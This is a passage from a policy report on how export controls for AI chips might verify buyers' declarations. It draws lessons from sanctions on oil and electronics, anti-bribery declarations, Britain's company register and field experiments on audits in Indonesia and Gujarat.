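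A ban on a named tanker does not depend on anyone's statement of what the oil cost. The tanker has a permanent identification number and satellites can photograph it, although its owner can switch off its tracking signal. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be a rule based on where a chip is rather than what its owner says about its use.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

Western chip makers stopped selling directly to Russia soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but their products kept appearing in its weapons. That year RUSI, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. In January 2024 the KSE Institute in Kyiv and an international working group on sanctions published an analysis of about 2,800 foreign components, roughly 72% of which came from companies headquartered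 in the United States. They also estimated that Russia's imports of goods it needs on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

Finding a component in a missile does not prove that a buyer lied. Russia had stocks from before the invasion, and many of the chips are ordinary parts that also go into cars and household appliances. Date codes printed on the chips can help settle the question. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, in January 2024. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies. The date codes showed that North Korea could not have finished the missile before March 2023. Within about ten months, therefore, chips had reached North Korea despite some of the world's strictest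 sanctions and gone into a missile that was fired at Ukraine.

In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how the American companies AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments controlled their sales. The companies sell much of their output through distributors, which sell to other distributors and to many thousands of customers. They required distributors to obey export law and told the senators that they opposed any use of their chips in Russian weapons. In September the subcommittee's majority staff concluded that the companies had done too little to find out whether distributors were complying and, in particular, had not audited them adequately.

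Even if all the companies' assurances were truthful, a customer two sales later could still send the chips to Russia. The manufacturer's contract binds only the first buyer, and the Senate staff found little checking even of that buyer.

Governments responded partly by asking for more promises. In 2023 BIS advised exporters to get written assurances from customers ordering items on a list of goods that Russia's arms industry especially needs. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods have had to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries outside the EU. The EU later also required exporters of the most sensitive items to assess the risk of diversion and take steps to reduce it.

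BIS tried a different method in June 2024, when it put eight addresses in Hong Kong on the Entity List. Many shell companies had registered there. Exporters then needed a licence to send controlled goods to any company at those addresses, whatever its name. A smuggler can rent another office, but this takes more effort than choosing a new name. The same method could work against chip smugglers who use shared offices, like the supposed seller in Colorado in the Gatekeeper case.

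### How AI chips compare

AI chips differ from other electronics in ways that make them much easier to check, although the failures in electronics look like the most direct warning for AI chips because the goods are similar and distributors handle both.

| | Number of items | Value | Traceability | Continuing support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Thousands in the Mexican case | Low per rifle | Serial number | Ammunition and spare parts, often available elsewhere |
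| Russian oil | One cargo per voyage | Tens of millions of dollars per cargo | The ship is traceable, but the oil can be blended or refined | None |
| Ordinary chips | About a trillion sold worldwide each year | Often less than a dollar | Usually a batch or date code | None |
| AI chips | Millions | Roughly $27,000 for an H200 | Serial number and, on modern chips, a secret key | Software updates and repairs, but the chip runs without them |

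Nobody could follow a trillion chips to their final users, and an inspection would cost more than most orders are worth. Auditing a data centre, however, costs little compared with the value of its contents. The weapons and accessories in the Heckler & Koch case were worth €3.73 million, which would buy only about 150 H200s, enough to fill 19 servers. An AI chip is also harder to hide in use than a microcontroller inside a missile, because it needs a server, cooling and plenty of electricity.

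Rifles are the closest comparison to AI chips for checking location. Rifles have serial numbers, an inspector can count them, and the recipient can agree to a visit in advance. But a person must have a rifle in hand to fire it, whereas a company in Shenzhen can use a chip in Johor remotely, so confirming where a chip is doesn't show who is using it.

Oil offers a better comparison for conditions on how chips are used. Under OFAC's guidance, the price cap stops applying to Russian crude once a foreign refinery has turned it into another product, because it no longer counts as Russian. A model trained on licensed chips is also a new product, and its weights can be sent elsewhere while the chips stay in place. The January 2026 rule restricts some of these transfers, but BIS has nothing like the price data that exposed false oil attestations.

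Russia could also leave the attestation system by buying old tankers. For now, Chinese companies have fewer alternatives to Nvidia's chips, so the threat of losing supplies should deter them more than it deterred oil traders.

Withholding support gives exporters less power over AI chips than over fighter jets. A government that sells fighter jets can ground them within months by withholding spare parts. A smuggled AI chip, however, keeps working with the software it already has, and its owner can get it repaired locally. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's advanced chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

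## How self-declarations have worked against bribery and hidden ownership

The cases from arms, oil and electronics show how false statements are discovered, but not how much checking increases honesty. Anti-corruption work offers better evidence on that. Governments ask exporters to declare that they pay no bribes, and companies to declare who owns them. Economists have also run two field experiments in which they changed the checks on people's statements and then independently measured the truth.

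### Declaring that nobody paid a bribe

Many governments run an export credit agency, which lends money to foreign buyers of the country's goods or insures exporters in case a buyer does not pay. If the exporter won the contract through bribery, the agency has used public money to support a crime. Agencies therefore ask for signed declarations before agreeing to help.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out what the declarations should cover in a recommendation of 2019, which replaced one from 2006. The exporter declares:

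- that neither it nor anyone acting for it, such as an agent, has bribed or will bribe anyone in the transaction
- whether any of them faces bribery charges, knows of a formal investigation, or has a bribery conviction from the past five years
- that the fees it pays its agents are for legitimate services only

The agency should refuse support if the exporter does not provide the declarations. If something looks risky, the agency should investigate further, for example by checking whether an agent's fee is reasonable. But the exporter has to name its agents and their fees only "upon demand", and a right to audit the exporter is one of several conditions the agency may add.

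An agency can look up a conviction in court records, but it has no similar way to check a promise that nobody has paid or will pay a bribe, and a dishonest exporter can sign that promise as easily as an honest one. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China similarly uses a laboratory test to check the chip's performance but relies solely on the exporter's statements for much of what the buyer will do.

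The recommendation is not binding. According to ECA Watch's *New OECD bribery and export credits recommendation* (2019), the OECD monitors it through surveys of the measures agencies have adopted, supported by regular workshops. Much of the evidence that agencies check exporters' statements therefore comes from the agencies themselves.

### The British dispute over agents

Bribes usually pass through a middleman. The OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) reports that three out of four concluded foreign bribery cases involved payments through intermediaries, and that 41% involved agents. An exporter can pay an agent a large commission and avoid asking what the agent does with the money.

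In May 2004 Britain's Export Credits Guarantee Department (ECGD) introduced rules to get more information about agents and, according to Insurance Times, to give itself greater rights to inspect exporters' documents. Exporters lobbied against the rules, and in November the department weakened them. Exporters now had to give anti-bribery undertakings only for companies they controlled, rather than for any affiliate involved in a deal, according to Probe International's *Corner House double victory* (2005). They no longer had to vouch for a joint venture in which they held a minority stake.

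The Corner House, a British campaign group, took the government to court, arguing that the department had consulted its corporate customers in detail but not campaigners. On 13 January 2005, as the hearing was about to begin, the government settled and agreed to a public consultation, according to The Corner House's *Exporters lobby ECGD to dilute its anti-corruption rules* (2005).

fDi Intelligence's *Tightening the rules* reports that the strongest submissions from both sides were about disclosing agents. Hawley (2005), in *Submission to the ECGD Interim Response to the Public Consultation*, argued for The Corner House that the department could not do its job without knowing who the agents were. She also considered its proposed audit clause too weak to reveal whether exporters were paying bribes.

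The final rules took effect on 1 July 2006. Global Trade Review's *UK responds to ECGD anti-bribery* lists the main changes. The department would ask exporters to identify their agents, and it promised to protect sensitive information when handling the names. It could audit an exporter's statements at any time, with notice, even if it did not suspect bribery. If an exporter broke the rules, the department could cancel its insurance or, for other kinds of support, recover the taxpayer's losses. In return, exporters no longer had to make statements about group companies that had no part in the contract.

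Both sides claimed some success. According to Probe International (2006), Hawley called the outcome "a genuine and important step", while the CBI, an employers' group, welcomed the department's acceptance of much of the business case.

The campaigners were right to concentrate on names, because officials can investigate a named agent and compare the fee with the work done, but can do little with a promise alone not to bribe. The department, now called UK Export Finance, asks for each agent's name and address, the amount and purpose of the commission, and the country where the exporter will pay it. The agencies in Australia, Brazil and Denmark look more closely at commissions above 5% of the contract's value.

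Chip licences offer a similar opportunity. Some of Nvidia's applications named the intermediaries that would handle its chips, which allowed the House Foreign Affairs Committee to identify possible smuggling fronts among them.

### What exposed the bribes

The OECD examined 263 bribery schemes that led to a final legal outcome between 1999 and June 2017. Companies reported 59 of them (22%) themselves. Requests for legal help from other countries exposed 7%, and the media and whistleblowers exposed about 2% each. The source was unknown for 55%.

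The list has no category for export credit agencies, so they were evidently not a major source of known detections, although the OECD considers them well placed to notice bribery. They may have contributed to some of the cases with unknown origins. The declarations they collect may also deter some bribery, which would not appear in a list of cases.

Airbus gave export credit agencies one of their best-known leads. In April 2016 it told UK Export Finance that it had found inaccuracies in what its applications said about overseas agents. The application form required exporters to report any changes to their answers. UK Export Finance passed the information to Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which opened an inquiry that July, and the British, French and German agencies all suspended support for Airbus deals. The questions about agents were specific enough that the answers could later be proved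 wrong. But the lead depended on Airbus coming forward, which it had a reason to do because it wanted further support.

A Finnish case shows how an intermediary can protect the company that hires it. Prosecutors alleged that Instrumentarium, a medical-supply company, had paid €8.3 million in bribes to win a €35.8 million hospital contract in Costa Rica. The money had gone to a distributor as a commission of 23% of the contract, more than four times the level at which some agencies start asking questions. Prosecutors also believed that Instrumentarium's executives had given Finland's foreign ministry false information to obtain a subsidy.

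In 2013 a Helsinki court acquitted three executives because it found too little evidence that they knew, or considered it highly likely, that the distributor would use the money for bribes. This test is close to the "knowledge" standard in US export law. Officials could enforce a fixed limit on commissions without proving what anybody knew. BIS took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it made a data centre's failure to supply customer records a red flag in itself.

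### Britain's register of company owners

Since 2016 most British companies have had to name the people who ultimately control them, officially called "people with significant control", usually because they hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register, publishes the names so that banks, journalists and trading partners can see who controls a company.

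At first the register relied on what companies declared. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House until recently had no power to verify the information it received. Its list of directors included Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. People nonetheless searched the register 16 billion times in 2025. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had already identified the lack of verified information as a weakness in 2018.

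The agency's clean-up gives some idea of the problem. It gained new powers in March 2024, and by May 2026 it had removed about 260,000 addresses (145,000 of company offices and 115,000 of officers) and 73,000 documents used to form companies, because it suspected that people had used them without consent.

These figures do not measure how many companies lied about their owners. The register's errors about ownership may be harder to find than its errors about addresses. Someone whose home address is used by a stranger's company may start receiving its letters and complain, but nobody has the same reason to complain when a company names the wrong owner and that person has agreed to be named.

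### What the identity checks added

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced compulsory identity checks, which began on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove their identity before they act for a company. Existing directors had up to a year, depending on when their company filed its annual confirmation statement. People with significant control must also prove their identity.

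People who run and control companies can verify their identity online for free with photo identification, or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. Each person then receives a code and uses it to link their verified identity to every company role they hold. According to Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025), the purpose is to confirm that these people "are who they say they are".

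An identity check does not confirm that people own what they claim to own. Someone with a genuine passport can pass the check and still hold shares for a hidden owner. Official guidance reproduced by govdiff (2025) also says that the check makes impersonation much more difficult "but not impossible".

Many people waited until the deadline approached. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had given Companies House their verified identity, according to Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) has the results for 11 November:

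| Measure | Result after almost a year |
|---|---|
| Companies that had met the requirements tied to their annual statement | 88.1% |
| Companies facing compliance or enforcement action | 11.4% |
| Verified appointments, as a share of those due | 85.55% (12.18 million) |
| Corrections to personal data | More than 75,000 |
| Inaccurate addresses found for people with significant control | 14,000 |

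About two million appointments were therefore overdue, held by a smaller number of people because one person can hold several. Some of these people may have forgotten, and others may be hiding something. Companies House plans to mark unverified people on the public register. A bank or chip exporter could then treat a missing check as a warning.

The results do not show whether the declared owners are the real ones. To find out, Companies House could pick companies at random and trace who receives their profits and who instructs their directors. The checks may still make shell companies harder to create. Companies House reports that better detection has stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company.

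Spotlight on Corruption lists several groups that the checks do not cover, including limited partnerships and companies that serve as directors of other companies. The government has not set a date for when the checks will cover them. Checks on people who file documents for companies will begin in November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*. A careful criminal can use these gaps to avoid checks that ordinary directors must complete.

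The penalties so far have been small. Courts have convicted 131 defendants of failing to file an annual statement in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse, and fined them a total of £32,745, or about £250 each. On 16 September 2026 a London court convicted the first three directors under the identity rules themselves and fined them between £80 and £307. The highest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague act as a director, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*.

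A £250 fine may prompt a forgetful director to act. But by the same calculation as for the chip broker, someone who gains £10,000 by staying hidden would profit on average from breaking the rule unless the chance of getting caught was above 98%. Companies House can also seek to have directors disqualified, and the Insolvency Service can shut down fake companies, so deterring such people depends on how often the two agencies use these stronger powers.

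### What happened when Indonesian villages expected an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on road building in Java that tested how audits affect people who handle public money. Unlike the tax game that researchers used to test honesty oaths, the experiment involved real projects and real losses.

Each of the 608 villages in the study was about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A village team bought the sand, rock and gravel, hired the workers, and then reported what it had spent. Normally, each village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them, after they had received their grants but before construction began, that the agency would certainly audit them. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

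To estimate what each road actually cost, Olken hired engineers who had no part in the audits. They dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Other staff asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is lost without theft. Olken counted the difference between a village's reported spending and the estimated cost as missing spending.

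In villages with the normal chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money for the road was missing. In villages that expected an audit, the share was 19.2%, or 8.5 percentage points lower. Estimates of the difference range from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the statistical method, and not all are statistically significant. Olken put the reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30%.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Some villages were audited both during and after construction, while others had only the later audit, which came after the engineers had taken their measurements. Missing spending fell by about the same amount in both groups.

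Even so, almost a fifth of the money was missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger. Such findings are suspicious but rarely prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Estimated missing spending in those audited villages was only 6%. This part of the evidence is weaker because Olken did not choose at random which villages had elections coming up.

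People also adapted to what the auditors examined. Villages rarely overstated prices, which anyone could check with a supplier, and instead claimed to have used more material than they had. When audits became certain, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine. Similarly, if BIS became good at checking where chips were, more chip smugglers might leave the chips in place and rent them to a barred user.

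Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. The invitations had little effect on total missing spending, but missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. Workers had a personal interest in their pay, whereas the cost of stolen gravel was shared by everyone.

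Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending when schools distributed them, though not in every version of the analysis. They had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because the heads gave them to people who supported the project. A reporting channel for chip diversion should likewise bypass the managers whose conduct employees might report. The result on wages is a reason to ask American chip customers whether sales to China have delayed their orders, since they have a direct interest in the answer.

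Olken estimated that the audits produced a net benefit of about $245 per village. Each audit cost about $335, or $500 including villagers' time and the economic cost of the extra taxes.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but many other schemes, including the laboratory tests in the January 2026 chip rule, let a company choose and pay whoever checks it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement.

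Their experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat concerned pollution, not corruption or exports, but it is relevant to chip inspections because the auditors had the same conflict of interest. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor and could hire someone else the following year if it did not like the report, so an auditor who wanted repeat business had a reason to find nothing wrong.

The state's rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be reapproved every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements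 they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 factories. About half kept the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
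4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' and less if they did not.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories that had kept it, without telling the auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

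Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Because the changes were introduced together, the researchers could not tell from the experiment how much each one contributed, but they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

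### Which features carry over to chip exports

The systems differ most in whether anyone makes random checks, who pays the checker, what the checker can compare a statement with, and what a liar stands to lose.

| System | Random checks | Who pays the checker | Comparison data | Penalty in practice | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export credit declarations | Not required | The government agency | Agents' names and fees, if the agency asks | Loss of support, refunds or prosecution | Accuracy unknown |
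| UK register since 2025 | Everyone in scope must prove identity; no routine check of ownership | The government, or the company if it uses an authorised firm | Identity documents | Fines of about £250 so far | 88.1% of companies complied; accuracy of ownership unknown |
| Indonesian roads | Every chosen village expected an audit | The project | Receipts and an inspection of the road | Public embarrassment; prosecution rare | Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% |
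| Gujarat, old system | None | The factory | None in normal use | Severe on paper for auditors | 29% of readings falsely reported as legal |
| Gujarat, new system | 20% of readings | A central fund | A second reading by engineers | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors | False reports fell by about 80% |

Only the new system in Gujarat had all four features, and it produced the largest measured improvement. The comparison with Indonesia is rough, because the Gujarat experiment measured false readings and the Indonesian one measured missing money.

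Random checks carry over well to countries that admit inspectors. Checks on chips are easier to repeat than checks on pollution, because a serial number is either there or not, while pollution varies from day to day. But in 2025 BIS visited the buyer before deciding on a licence for fewer than one in every 500 applications, whereas even the Indonesian villages in the comparison group had a one in 25 chance of an audit. Random checks hardly carry over to China, where Beijing decides whether and when a visit takes place.

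Independent payment needs no foreign government's consent, so Washington could adopt it for chips fairly easily. BIS could assign and pay the laboratories that test H200s in the same way. Gujarat is also a reason for caution about the proposal for BIS-accredited auditors, who would compete on price. Factories in Gujarat could buy cheap audits because the auditors skipped the work. If BIS repeated 20% of the proposal's 840 yearly inspections, it would need to make 168 visits, equal to about 9% of the checks it made in 2025.

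Only some statements about chips can be checked against other data. A manufacturer's list of serial numbers can expose a false statement about location, much as the holes in the road exposed false claims about gravel. Company registers can help check ownership, though Britain's identity checks would not reveal a willing front man. For statements about use, the data centre that made the statement usually holds the best records. Outsiders can use its electricity consumption to check how heavily the chips are being used, but not on whose behalf.

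Penalties were credible in Gujarat because the regulator already used them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. The closest equivalent for BIS is refusing to license more chips. Like exposure before an Indonesian village election, this penalty works best on those with future prospects to lose, so it would hurt a growing data-centre operator far more than a shell company.
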